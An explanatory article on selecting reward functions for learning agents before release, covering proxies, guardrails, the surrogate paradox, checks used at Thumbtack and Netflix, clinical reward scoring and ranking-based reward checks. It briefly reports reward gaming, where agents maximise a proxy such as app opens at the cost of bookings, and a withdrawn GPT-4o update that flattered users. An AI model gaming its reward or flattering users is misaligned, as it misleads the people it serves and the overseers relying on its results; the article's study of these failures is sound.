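# Selecting a reward function for a learning agent before deployment

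## What is being chosen, and why the choice comes before release

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The people who build the system write the reward function, the rule that computes this reward as a number. Engineers use reinforcement learning to choose which notifications to send, control robots and train language models. Selecting a reward function before deployment means working out what behaviour each of several candidates would produce, then choosing one before any user encounters the system.

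Suppose an app for booking plumbers and electricians sends each user one of five notifications every morning. A learning program, called the agent, chooses which one. The state is the information the agent has about the user at that moment (city, last visit, past bookings), and the action is the notification it chooses. The reward function gives 1 point if the user opens the app that day and 0 if not. The agent chooses according to its policy, which assigns a probability to each notification in each state.

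Over a week the agent collects seven rewards from one user, and their total is the return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) defines the return as R(s₀,a₀) + γR(s₁,a₁) + γ²R(s₂,a₂) + …, where R(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training adjusts the policy to raise its expected return, which is the average over users and chance. The agent starts by sending messages more or less at random, then becomes more likely to send those that got similar users to open the app.

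Bookings play no part in this loop, so if a joke gets more people to open the app than a reminder about a dripping tap does, the trained agent will send jokes.

### The reward, the algorithm and the policy

When the notifications turn out badly, it is tempting to blame "the algorithm", but that word covers separate things. The reward function scores behaviour. The learning algorithm turns those scores into a policy. Users only ever meet the policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a benchmark study of automated reward writing, puts the relation in one line:

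R* ∈ arg max E[F(A(R))]

R is a candidate reward, A is the learning procedure that produces a trained policy, and F is the designer's measure of how well that policy does the job. E averages over randomness in training. The best reward, R*, is the one whose trained policy scores highest on F on average. The formula does not include the reward the agent collects during training.

The choice of R can make a large difference even when everything else is held fixed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* documents a run in which a language model wrote eight reward functions for a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. All eight were valid code, and the researchers trained a policy on each with the same algorithm and the same million steps of practice. The best policy pressed the button in 89% of attempts and the worst in none.

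Those percentages depend on the learning algorithm as well as the reward function. Knox's *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reports experiments in a small test world where an agent must keep itself fed and watered. Rankings of reward functions under one learning setup had almost no correlation with rankings under another. In the accompanying user study, one expert tried and dropped a reward function that reached a mean score of 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN, then settled on one that reached 1,031 with the same algorithm. A team should therefore train agents on its candidate reward functions using the algorithm and settings it plans to release.

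A trained policy is also ambiguous evidence about its reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a bad result may come from a bad reward or from training that failed to optimise a good one, and that watching the policy cannot show which is the cause. Good results can mislead as well. Suppose the user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, while the reward ranks them A, C, B. As long as the agent can reach A, it does what the user wants. If A becomes unavailable after release, the agent will pursue C, the user's last choice.

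### Why scores under two rewards cannot be compared

Suppose the booking app has two candidate rewards. Reward A gives 1 point for each same-day open. Reward B gives 2 points for each price quote requested within a week and subtracts 5 for each user who turns off notifications. The team trains one policy on each reward and gets these (invented) results.

| Per 1,000 messages | Policy trained on reward A | Policy trained on reward B |
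|---|---|---|
| Same-day opens | 120 | 90 |
| Quote requests within a week | 20 | 30 |
| Users switching notifications off | 6 | 2 |
| Bookings within 30 days | 8 | 11 |
| Score under reward A | 120 | 90 |
| Score under reward B | 10 | 50 |

The two policies' training scores can't be compared directly, because each is measured under its own reward. The training logs would show 120 for the first policy and 50 for the second. The 120 is a count of opens, while the 50 combines quote requests and opt-outs using arbitrary weights. Multiplying every number in reward B by ten would raise the second policy's score to 500 without changing the messages it sends. Each policy also wins under the reward that trained it, but training is meant to produce that result, so it doesn't help the team choose which to release. The team can decide by comparing the outcomes that are recorded for both policies and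 that the company cares about: 11 bookings against 8, and 2 opt-outs against 6.

Rescaling is one case of a general result. Gleave and colleagues treat two rewards as equivalent when one equals the other times a positive constant, plus a term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns any fixed value to each state and s′ is the state that follows s. Over a sequence of steps, these terms cancel except for a contribution from the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. Equivalent rewards therefore have the same best policies, even though their returns can differ by any amount.

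Some changes that look harmless fall outside this family. Knox notes that adding a constant to every reward is safe when all possible sequences from a given state have the same length, but many tasks don't meet that condition. For example, an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal will try to reach it quickly. Adding 2 to each reward makes the agent gain 1 point per step, so its best plan is to never reach the goal.

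Rewards learned from people's judgements have the same looseness. The usual method shows people two answers to one question, asks which is better, and fits a scoring model to the replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) sets out the standard version, in which the probability that people prefer answer y to answer z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so the predicted share of people who prefer the first answer is 88% whether the scores are 3 and 1 or 103 and 101. A language model that averages 103 under one learned reward is therefore not necessarily better than one that averages 3 under another.

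Knox recommends rewards whose totals are easy to interpret. For example, if the reward is −1 per step, the return is the negative of the time taken, and if it is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the expected return is the probability of winning. This makes each candidate easier to check, but seconds can't be compared directly with probabilities, so the candidates still have to be compared on shared outcomes.

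### Proxies, targets and guardrails

In the example, bookings within 30 days are the target outcome, the result the organisation wants. They come too late to learn from day by day, so the team instead rewards a proxy, a quicker result that stands in for bookings, which could be an open or a quote request. The opt-out rate is a guardrail outcome, a result that must not get worse whatever happens to bookings.

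These names describe roles, and the same quantity can have different roles in different organisations. *LLM-Based Intelligent Notification Composition* (2026) lists click rate and order value among its primary outcomes, whereas a marketplace would probably treat a click as a proxy. Its guardrails include opt-outs, mutes, complaints and the risk that users uninstall the app. It recommends treating guardrails as hard constraints, so that no gain elsewhere can make up for a violation. Reward B is less strict, because five extra quote requests earn 10 points and so make up for two lost users.

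*Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) uses "offline" to mean working from historical data without being able to gather more. People also use the term more loosely for any evaluation done before real users encounter the policy, whether on old records, in a simulator or on a fixed set of test questions.

The main reason to choose a reward offline is that live results take a long time to arrive. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads*, Lee, Dash and colleagues (2026) describe choosing rewards for push notifications at Thumbtack, an online marketplace, where the target was a conversion within 30 days. They warn that a misaligned reward can damage such a delayed outcome for weeks before anyone notices. The time a live test needs to give a trustworthy answer is roughly the sum of the delay before the proxy reward arrives, the time to enrol enough users, and the time the target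 outcome takes to mature. More traffic shortens only the enrolment time. In their simulations, an agent whose reward arrived 14 days late had not settled on a good policy after 60 days. A team with eight candidate rewards could test them all at once, but each would get only an eighth of the users, and some users would get the worst candidate.

### One-step choices, sequences and language models

A reward's effects are easier or harder to predict depending on the kind of decision the agent makes. In the simplest kind, the contextual bandit, the agent sees a situation, picks one action and receives one reward, and its action has no effect on the next situation. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* gives the example of medical treatment, where doctors learn how a patient fared on the treatment given but not how the same patient would have fared on another. Notification systems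 are usually treated as contextual bandits, though this is a simplification because a user who has had six messages this week may ignore the seventh. This kind of damage tends to show up in the guardrail metrics.

In sequential problems, the action changes what comes next. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat, where switching the heater on now makes the room warmer at the next reading. Games, robots and cars also involve sequential problems. In these problems the designer also chooses the discount factor, γ, because changing it can change the best policy even if the rewards stay the same. Knox gives an example in which the agent repeats one of two loops forever. The first loop gives 1 point on its first step, and the second gives 2 points on its second step. The first loop is best when γ is below 0.5, and the second is best when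 γ is above 0.5. Researchers have simulators for games and many robot tasks, and Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that they can generate millions of sequences from a policy at almost no cost, but nobody has a simulator of that quality for people reading notifications.

With language models, the state is the prompt and the action is the whole response. Lambert notes that, unlike in the textbook setup, training starts from a model that already writes well, one reward usually covers the complete response, and the response does not determine the next prompt. The problem is therefore again close to a bandit, although long conversations can be treated as sequences. The reward comes from a reward model fitted to human preferences or from a second language model acting as judge. Most recipes also subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, scaled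 by a coefficient β. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the starting model to increase reward, so one reward model can yield quite different policies.

Companies often combine several such signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the set of signals and their relative weights shape the model's final behaviour. Changing the weights therefore creates a new candidate reward, even if the signals stay the same. OpenAI published the piece after withdrawing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

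### From candidates to release

The checks that need the fewest resources come first. Lee and colleagues require a candidate to pass the early checks before its predicted gain is considered. They use offline checks to catch failures, and passing them only qualifies a candidate for a live test. *Contextual Bandit Applications in Customer Support Bot* (2021) describes a similar requirement. A new policy had to show a higher estimated reward than the existing one, with low variance, before it could enter an online experiment, which limited the harm to actual users. A candidate that fails can be revised and start the checks again. The full list of steps follows.

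1. Name the target and guardrail outcomes, which rules out judging candidates by their own scores or by a measure picked once the results are in.
2. Check each candidate reward against those outcomes and against people's rankings of behaviour, to rule out rewards that favour the wrong actions before anyone pays for full training.
3. Predict what each remaining candidate's policy would do, in a simulator or by off-policy evaluation (estimating a new policy's results from records of an old one), and rule out those that would clearly miss the target or break a guardrail.
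4. Summarise the predictions on the same outcomes and in the same units, so that reviewers can discard any option that another matches or beats on every count.
5. Choose among what is left, where people rule out the trade-offs they are unwilling to accept.
6. Test the chosen policy on a limited number of real users, which can rule out a candidate whose predicted gains fail to appear.
7. Release in stages with the old policy ready to return; this rules out nothing in advance, but it limits how long a harm that the test missed can go on.

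## Naming the outcome and checking that each candidate reward moves it

A target outcome needs a definition precise enough that two analysts with the same records would compute the same number. "More bookings" is too vague. For the booking app, a usable definition is the share of message recipients who complete a booking within 30 days. The denominator then includes people who ignored the message, and a quote request does not count as a booking. If the team divided bookings by opens instead, it could raise the figure just by sending messages that fewer people open.

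Choosing the time window also takes judgement, because a longer window captures more of what the organisation cares about but also more that the agent couldn't influence. In *MEDR*, a study of rewards for intensive-care treatment, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) count deaths before discharge from intensive care rather than deaths within 90 days. They argue that an agent penalised for a death 60 days after discharge could wrongly learn that stabilising and discharging patients is a mistake. However, the shorter window counts a patient who leaves intensive care alive and dies a week later as a success.

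To choose guardrails, a team can ask what would get worse if the agent became very good at raising the proxy. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 online platforms and 4 universities, who named content quality, pricing and aggressive monetisation in games as areas where short-run and long-run effects are more likely to have opposite signs. Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active on most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered, and by three months it exceeded the comparison group's. In both cases the option with the better early usage figures was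 the worse one, so a team that changes what people see needs a guardrail that measures quality directly, such as complaints or survey ratings.

Each guardrail also needs a numerical limit, which the team should write down before training starts. A team that sets the limit after seeing the results will be tempted to set it just above whatever its favourite candidate scored. In the earlier example, the policy trained on opens caused 6 opt-outs per 1,000 messages, so it would fail a limit of 4.

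### Where candidate rewards come from

The simplest candidates are formulas with hand-set weights. *Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company builds them. Netflix wants members to stay subscribed, but a renewal comes late and gives little information about any single recommendation. The company therefore trains on a proxy computed from members' responses to a recommended title, such as playing it, finishing it or giving it a thumbs-up. A hypothetical formula might give 1 point for a play, 3 for finishing and 5 for a thumbs-up. A simpler one gives 1 point for a play and nothing else. Pan and colleagues call this play-only reward a strong baseline, but warn that relying on it too heavily promotes clickbait.

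They use the term "reward engineering" for improving these formulas. Someone forms a hypothesis about which behaviour indicates lasting satisfaction, and the team then writes a new proxy, trains a policy on it and runs an A/B test. These four stages include no separate check between writing the proxy and training on it. The check described below would fit there.

Some of the signals in the formula arrive late or never. A member may watch ten minutes of a series on the first day and take weeks to finish it, and many people never give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Netflix therefore uses a separate model to predict the missing signals from the feedback so far, and the reward combines observed and predicted values. Waiting for every signal would leave the policy out of date and especially bad at recommending new titles. Under the invented weights, suppose a member has played a series and the model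 gives a 40% chance of finishing and a 10% chance of a thumbs-up. The reward is then 1 + 3 × 0.4 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.7. A week later the member has watched four more episodes, the model's estimates rise to 80% and 20%, and the reward for the same recommendation becomes 4.4.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this procedure adds no new information about the member, since the predictions come from the early signals. They argue that people can reason more easily about a simple function of thumbs-up than about a complicated function of early viewing patterns. They also report that improved models have repeatedly scored higher offline but produced flat or negative results in A/B tests. They usually trace this to a proxy that doesn't fully match long-term satisfaction, and they adjust the proxy until the live results turn positive. That is reasonable, although a team that keeps adjusting and retesting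 will eventually get a positive result by luck.

Netflix still uses learned rewards in its newer systems. *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a recommender that the company built on a language model. Reward models score each past engagement, and the score becomes that example's weight in training. Some of these models give more weight to engagements that tend to bring members back or lead them to explore more of the catalogue. Others shift weight between films, games and live events to meet business requirements. In a four-week A/B test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the company's core metric rose by a statistically significant 0.006%. The test compared the whole new recommender with the old one, so it doesn't show how much the rewards contributed.

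#### Surveys

Plays and completions record what people did, and a platform can also ask them how they felt about it. *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than two million survey responses on a commercial recommendation platform. People who had finished the same share of an item rated it quite differently, so completion alone is a poor guide to satisfaction. But ratings are scarce. Only about 2% of users respond to the survey, and the platform gets roughly one rating for every few thousand engagements.

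The researchers trained a model to predict the probability that a user would rate an item 4 or 5 out of 5. They first multiplied the engagement reward by this probability, which reduced unsatisfying engagement but did not significantly increase satisfying engagement. They then set the reward to zero whenever the probability fell below 0.75. An item with 10 units of engagement and a probability of 0.7 earns 7 points under the first rule and none under the second. At a probability of 0.8, it earns 8 points under both, so the second rule gives the agent a much stronger reason to choose the item users are more likely to rate highly.

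In a live test lasting over a month, the second version raised satisfying engagement by 0.23% and cut unsatisfying engagement by 0.93%. Those figures are weaker evidence because they rely on another model's predictions of satisfaction. Likes also rose by 0.53% and dislikes fell by 1.11%, which is better evidence because Christakopoulou and colleagues had not used either signal to train the satisfaction model.

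#### Predictors of the late outcome

A team can also fit a model that predicts the target from early signals, and reward the agent with the prediction, which statisticians call a surrogate index. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) presents a method that updates its estimate of the eventual reward each time a new signal arrives. In an A/B test on a service with hundreds of millions of users, the method beat others that learned only from short-term proxies or only from the delayed reward.

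The specialists in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop were more cautious about elaborate indices. When such an index moves, staff often can't explain why, and they stop trusting it. Participants also said that the short-run version of the target is often hard to beat as a predictor, for example when this week's active users are used to predict active users in six months. They made an exception for rare purchases such as travel bookings, and plumbing jobs surely belong in the same group. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, methods based on ordinary usage records often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, at times with the wrong sign. However, two organisations at the workshop reported that launch decisions based on their indices mostly agreed with decisions based on the true outcomes.

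#### Language models

Language models can write reward functions from a description of the task, as one did for the button-pressing robot arm. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tested this on three simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and driving on a highway. With an extremely detailed description of the intended reward, the model often wrote a function that was no closer to that reward than one it wrote without the description.

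An alternative called EARS gives the language model the smaller task of proposing features. One model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator, and they discuss what people might care about. They drop whatever the system cannot measure and write the rest as short programs, each with a plausible minimum and maximum. For the pandemic task, the features might be the share of the population in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and hospital capacity. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature and each w is its weight.

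EARS learns the weights from comparisons between imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown versus more cases under looser rules. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, which makes the choice easier. The method picks the pairs on which plausible weightings disagree most, because answers about those pairs narrow down the weights fastest. Collecting the answers doesn't require running a policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that the resulting rewards came closer to the intended ones than directly prompted rewards did. However, the answers in these experiments came from a known reward function or a language model, so the results don't show how well the method works with real people. EARS also doesn't establish whether the features track the target.

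### The surrogate paradox

All these methods produce proxies. A proxy can pass the obvious check, that users who score highly on it also do well on the target, and still make the target worse when used as the reward. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

Suppose the booking app sends each of three messages to 1,000 randomly chosen users, with these invented results.

| Message | Opens | Bookings by users who opened | Bookings by users who didn't | All bookings |
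|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 200 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Seasonal tip | 140 | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Repair reminder | 80 | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Of the 3,000 users, 420 opened their message, and 20 of those (4.8%) then booked. Among the 2,580 who didn't open it, only 7 (0.3%) booked. Openers were about 18 times as likely to book, and the correlation between opening and booking was +0.16. These figures alone don't establish that opens are a good proxy for bookings.

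Comparing messages leads to the opposite conclusion. The joke has the most opens and the fewest bookings, the reminder has the reverse, and the rank correlation between opens and bookings across the three messages is −1. An agent rewarded for opens will learn to send the joke to everyone, which brings 6 bookings per 1,000 users, compared with 9 from choosing messages at random and 12 from always sending the reminder.

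Both results are correct, but only the second concerns something the agent can change. A person with a dripping tap is more likely to open a message from a repairs app and to book a plumber, whatever the message says. This is enough to correlate opening with booking across users. The agent can only change the message, and the joke gets its extra opens mostly from people with nothing to repair.

Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, give a similar example from video streaming. Members with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so viewing appears to have a bigger effect on retention than it does. A change to the service might raise total viewing but lower retention if it greatly increased viewing among members who were never going to cancel and slightly reduced it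 among members close to cancelling.

To guard against this, a team can compare actions instead of users. It calculates the average proxy and the average target for each action, then checks whether both averages rank the actions in the same order. The records should come from messages assigned to customers at random. If the old policy sent jokes mainly to loyal customers, the joke's booking rate would partly reflect those customers' loyalty. The company also needs to have waited for the target's full window to pass after sending the messages.

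### Thumbtack's tests of the action-level check

Lee and colleagues made this comparison the first step of their screening protocol at Thumbtack. They tested it on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. They spaced the actions' true success rates evenly between 10% and 30%, then built a proxy by adding a bonus to each outcome, giving the worst action the largest bonus. The proxy's correlation with the target was +0.77 across individual users but −1.0 across actions. A policy that maximised the proxy always chose the worst action and did 50% worse than random choice.

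The 50% follows from the rates they chose, because the worst action succeeds 10% of the time and a random one succeeds 20% of the time on average. It doesn't measure how much damage a bad proxy would do in a real product. Their control, in which the bonuses favoured the better actions, is more useful. Its user-level correlation was +0.80, almost the same as with the harmful proxy, so that measure barely distinguishes the good proxy from the harmful one. The action-level correlation in the control was +1.0, and the policy found the best action.

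Because a critic could object that they had built the trap themselves, Lee and colleagues repeated the test on a public dataset of forest plots, each with one of seven types of tree cover. The agent names a plot's type and succeeds if it is right. The proxy is a classifier's confidence in each type. Some types are rare, and engineers often compensate by giving rare classes more weight in training. Lee and colleagues weighted each type by (1/share)ᵍ, where share is the fraction of plots with that type, and raised g from 0 to 4.

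| Value of g | Policy's accuracy compared with always naming the best single type | Correlation across types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +50% | +1.0 |
| 2 | −27% | +0.21 |
| 4 | −83% | −0.82 |

As the weighting grew, the classifier became too confident in rare types, and the policy named them too often. This time an ordinary training adjustment, rather than a planted misleading bonus, had turned a good proxy into a harmful one. The correlation across individual plots fell too slowly to show the problem early. It was still +0.32 at g = 2, when the policy already did worse than a single fixed answer, and +0.05 at g = 3.

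The check across types was also late to detect the damage. It was +0.21 at g = 2 and turned negative only at g = 3, so a team looking only for a negative sign would have missed the problem at g = 2. Lee and colleagues present the experiment as a success for the check, which is true for severe misalignment, but the middle row of the table shows that a weakly positive result gives little reassurance.

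Weighting rare classes is not always a mistake. Christakopoulou and colleagues also gave extra weight to the rarer unsatisfied survey responses when they trained their satisfaction model, then recalibrated its predictions to match the true proportion of satisfied users. They report that balancing and recalibration mattered for the live gains. A team that uses a classifier's output as a reward should do the same and run the action-level check on the recalibrated scores.

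The only case from a live product comes from Thumbtack, which had been training its notification agent on a same-day signal. The signal rose with conversions across users, but across messages the correlation was about −0.8, so messages that converted worse tended to receive higher rewards. Measuring the signal over a longer window made the correlation across messages positive.

This is weak evidence because there were only five messages. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, and 8 of those orders give a rank correlation of −0.8 or lower, so two unrelated rankings would correlate this negatively about 7% of the time even if the team knew each message's true averages, and it had only noisy estimates. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the result as a warning sign. Their rule is to stop if the correlation is clearly negative, and otherwise to flag any doubt and continue. They set no numerical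 threshold because one would be falsely precise with so few actions. They later tested a replacement reward in a live trial.

The check can also fail when different users need different messages. In another of Lee and colleagues' artificial datasets, each message works best for an equal share of users, so all the messages have the same average success rate. Ranking them by those averages would not test the reward, even though choosing the right message for each user would double the success rate. A team can instead repeat the comparison within groups of users. *PROXIMA* (2026), a framework for testing proxy metrics, automatically searches for groups in which the proxy moves in the opposite direction from the overall long-term result. Its example is extra watch time, which might predict that new users will stay but mean that heavy users are tiring of the content. However, smaller groups give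 noisier averages, and a team that checks dozens of them will find some reversals by chance.

### What past experiments add

Five messages give only five points to compare. A company that has run hundreds of A/B tests has hundreds of points, because each test shows how one change moved both the proxy and the target. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) uses past tests to combine several quickly measured metrics into one proxy for later tests.

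Using many small experiments creates a statistical problem. Suppose one test's treatment group happens to contain more people with dripping taps. Opens and bookings will both look higher in that group, even if the change did nothing. Across many small tests, these accidents make the proxy and the target appear to move together. Bibaut and colleagues show that adding more experiments does not remove this bias from the standard method if each experiment stays small.

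Their solution is to split each experiment's users in half and take the proxy from one half and the target from the other. A lucky draw in the first half then has no connection with luck in the second. With one proxy, their estimate of its effect on the target is

β = Σ S₁Y₂ / Σ S₁S₂

where S₁ and S₂ are the average proxy values in the two halves of an experimental group, Y₂ is the average target in the second half, and the sums run over all the groups. A negative β means that changes which raised the proxy tended to lower the target. A team with few users per message could split them in the same way when it compares messages.

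Past experiments also give some idea of how common reversals are. Most participants in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop considered them rare, and thought the published literature exaggerates their frequency because surprising results get published. At Netflix, an analysis of 200 A/B tests found that the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft reported that it could not find any experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

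These figures offer only limited reassurance for reward selection. The Netflix analysis looked at early versions of the long-term outcome, whereas a same-day open is a different quantity from a booking. The changes in those experiments also came largely from staff who were trying to improve the product. A learning agent searches for whatever raises its reward, so if some action raises opens but lowers bookings, the agent will tend to find it. The action-level check takes little work once the data exist, so a team has little reason to skip it even if reversals are rare. Few companies have enough long experiments to do the fuller analysis. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long-term experiment for building and validating these proxies.

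### Scoring clinical rewards on patient records

In intensive care, researchers can't give patients random treatments to see which reward is best. Xu and colleagues developed medR, a method for choosing among candidate rewards using only hospital records. They applied it to drug and fluid doses for sepsis, ventilator settings, and dialysis intensity.

A language model first receives statistics about each measurement in the records, including how often it is missing and how strongly it correlates with death. The model selects the measurements that matter for the disease, repeating the selection several times and keeping those that win a majority. Clinicians then review its choices and reasons. Next, the model writes several candidate reward functions of the form

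R = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a)

Φ is a health score that rises as measurements approach their healthy ranges and gives older measurements less weight. It also shrinks as the stay goes on, to discourage unnecessarily long stays. C(a) is a treatment penalty that grows with the dose, and λ sets its weight. The agent therefore gains reward when the patient improves and loses some for heavy treatment.

Xu and colleagues then compute the total reward that each candidate would have assigned to each patient's actual treatment, and correlate these totals with three quantities:

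- **Survival:** whether the patient lived, plus the share of hours in which a standard organ-failure score stayed close to its level on admission.
- **Confidence:** how recent the measurements were, so that a reward scores badly if it pays most when doctors were working from old data.
- **Competence:** how much the patient's health score improved, minus a penalty for the size of the dose.

They choose the candidate on the trade-off frontier that is closest to a perfect score on all three. The winning rewards had the following correlations.

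| Task | Patients | Survival | Confidence | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 7,501 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Ventilation | 2,168 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Dialysis | 857 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |

Using three measures changed which reward looked best. For sepsis, a reward that GPT-5 wrote from a plain description scored 0.73 on survival, higher than medR's 0.68, but only 0.50 on competence. A team that looked at survival alone would have picked the GPT-5 reward. According to Xu and colleagues, its survival score comes from inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment.

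The correlations still compare different patients, so they have the same weakness as the comparison of users who opened a message with users who didn't. How ill a patient was on arrival affects both the measurements and the chance of survival. Xu and colleagues argue against training directly on survival for a similar reason, since a robust patient may live despite poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. The same objection applies to their survival score. A reward could have a high correlation because it reflects how ill patients were, even if it is no use for judging which treatment would have helped them.

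The form of the reward makes this more likely. As with the equivalent rewards discussed earlier, most of the Φ terms cancel, so the total over a stay is the discounted health score at the last reading, minus the score at the first, minus treatment penalties. Patients who are about to die usually have bad final readings whatever their doctors did, so some correlation with survival is almost guaranteed. The competence measure has a similar problem because both it and the reward increase when measurements move towards healthy ranges, and both subtract a penalty for dose.

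The survival measure also shows how easy it is to write a target down incorrectly. As written, its formula counts an hour only if the organ-failure score is close to the patient's level at admission, so a patient whose organs have recovered well beyond that level earns no credit.

An action-level check would be more informative, but these records don't support a simple one. Doctors chose treatments based on how ill each patient was, so average survival by dose would mostly show that sicker patients get more drugs. The sepsis task also has 25 possible dose combinations at every hour, and a trained policy may choose ones that doctors rarely used.

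Xu and colleagues then trained policies and estimated their results from the records. For sepsis, the estimated score was −12.4 for the medR policy and −54.5 for the doctors' decisions. For dialysis, medR scored −34.7 and a policy trained only on survival scored −35.0, with wide and overlapping uncertainty ranges. The scores came from a reward written by another language model, so they aren't estimates of how many patients would live. Xu and colleagues say that any clinical use would first require rigorous prospective validation, meaning a study of new patients, along with human oversight.

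## Comparing a candidate reward with people's rankings of behaviour

Checking a reward against outcomes means waiting for the outcomes, but people can often judge behaviour sooner. For example, a driving instructor can watch two clips of a car and say which shows better driving without waiting for accident statistics.

A team can use such judgements to test a candidate reward before training anything. People rank some examples of behaviour from best to worst. The team calculates the total reward the candidate would give each example, sorts the examples by that total, and compares the two orders. For the booking app, an example might be one user's week of messages. A reviewer would probably rank a week with two timely repair reminders above a week of seven jokes. A reward for each opened message might reverse that order, and the team could discover this in an afternoon.

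### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this comparison into a single number, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A trajectory is a record of the states an agent passed through and the actions it took. The coefficient is Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

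The counts cover every pair of examples that the person compared:

- P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order.
- Q is the number they put in opposite orders.
- X₀ is the number that tie under the reward but not in the person's ranking.
- Y₀ is the number that tie in the person's ranking but not under the reward.

The result is 1 when the orders match and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, it equals twice the share of agreeing pairs, minus one. The person can skip some pairs, but the answers must be consistent, so someone who puts A above B and B above C also has to put A above C.

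Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car that can complete its trip safely, stay parked or crash. The reward function gives these outcomes returns of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option is to drive in a way that completes the trip safely 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Behaviour | Return | Order by return | A person's order |
|---|---|---|---|
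| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% risk of a crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four options make six pairs. The two orders agree on five and disagree on whether the risky drive ranks above staying parked, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

Without the risky option, the coefficient would be 1, because the reward puts safe trips, parked cars and crashes in the same order as the person does. That order doesn't show how much crash risk is acceptable under the reward in return for arriving. With these numbers, driving scores higher than parking whenever the chance of a crash is below one in six. A crash penalty above 90 would correct the order at a 10% risk, but a reviewer who wanted the car to stay parked even at a 1% risk would need a penalty above 990.

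Ties lower the score. Suppose a simpler reward gives 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise. Parking and crashing now tie, and the risky drive, worth 0.9, still ranks above parking. So P = 4, Q = 1 and X₀ = 1, and the coefficient is 3/√(6 × 5) = 0.55.

The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, so one serious error barely lowers the score if the reward gets many easy pairs right. Twelve examples make 66 pairs, and a reward that got only the parked-versus-risky pair wrong would score 0.97. The coefficient also ignores where in the order the errors fall, although training pushes the agent towards the behaviour the reward ranks highest. A reward that puts the worst of the twelve examples first and orders the rest correctly disagrees with the person on 11 pairs and scores 0.67. Another that only reverses the bottom six disagrees on 15 pairs and scores 0.55, but it is probably safer to train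 on because it puts the right example first. A team should therefore read the list of disagreements as well as the score. Still, in two small user studies, practitioners who had the coefficient chose or tuned rewards more successfully.

### Choosing the examples

A useful check should give equivalent rewards the same score. Muslimani and colleagues prove that multiplying every reward by a positive number, adding a constant, or adding the term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) described earlier does not change the coefficient. The proofs assume tasks that never end, so adding a constant can still change the order when episodes differ in length.

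The result for Φ also requires both examples in a pair to start from the same state, or from the same distribution of states. Adding the Φ terms lowers each return by Φ(s₀), the value Φ assigns to the starting state. Suppose a trip from home has a return of 10 and a trip from the office has a return of 8. If Φ is 5 at home and 0 at the office, the returns become 5 and 8. The order flips even though both rewards have the same best policy. In the booking app, reviewers should therefore compare different weeks of messages to the same user.

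The examples also need to vary. If every clip shows competent driving, the ranking can't test how the reward treats bad driving. Muslimani and colleagues suggest taking examples from partly trained agents, and tried this in the food-and-water test world mentioned earlier. They took four trajectories each from weak, middling and strong performers, then scored 54 reward functions on these twelve examples and on a set of 1,200. Over 50 repeats, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83, so they put about nine in ten pairs of rewards in the same order. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 examples and 0.98 with 100.

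Those figures are probably optimistic for real products, because the test world is a grid of only 16 squares and the rankings came from the task's own score, so they contained no human mistakes. Going from 12 examples to 25 seems well worth the extra hour of a reviewer's time.

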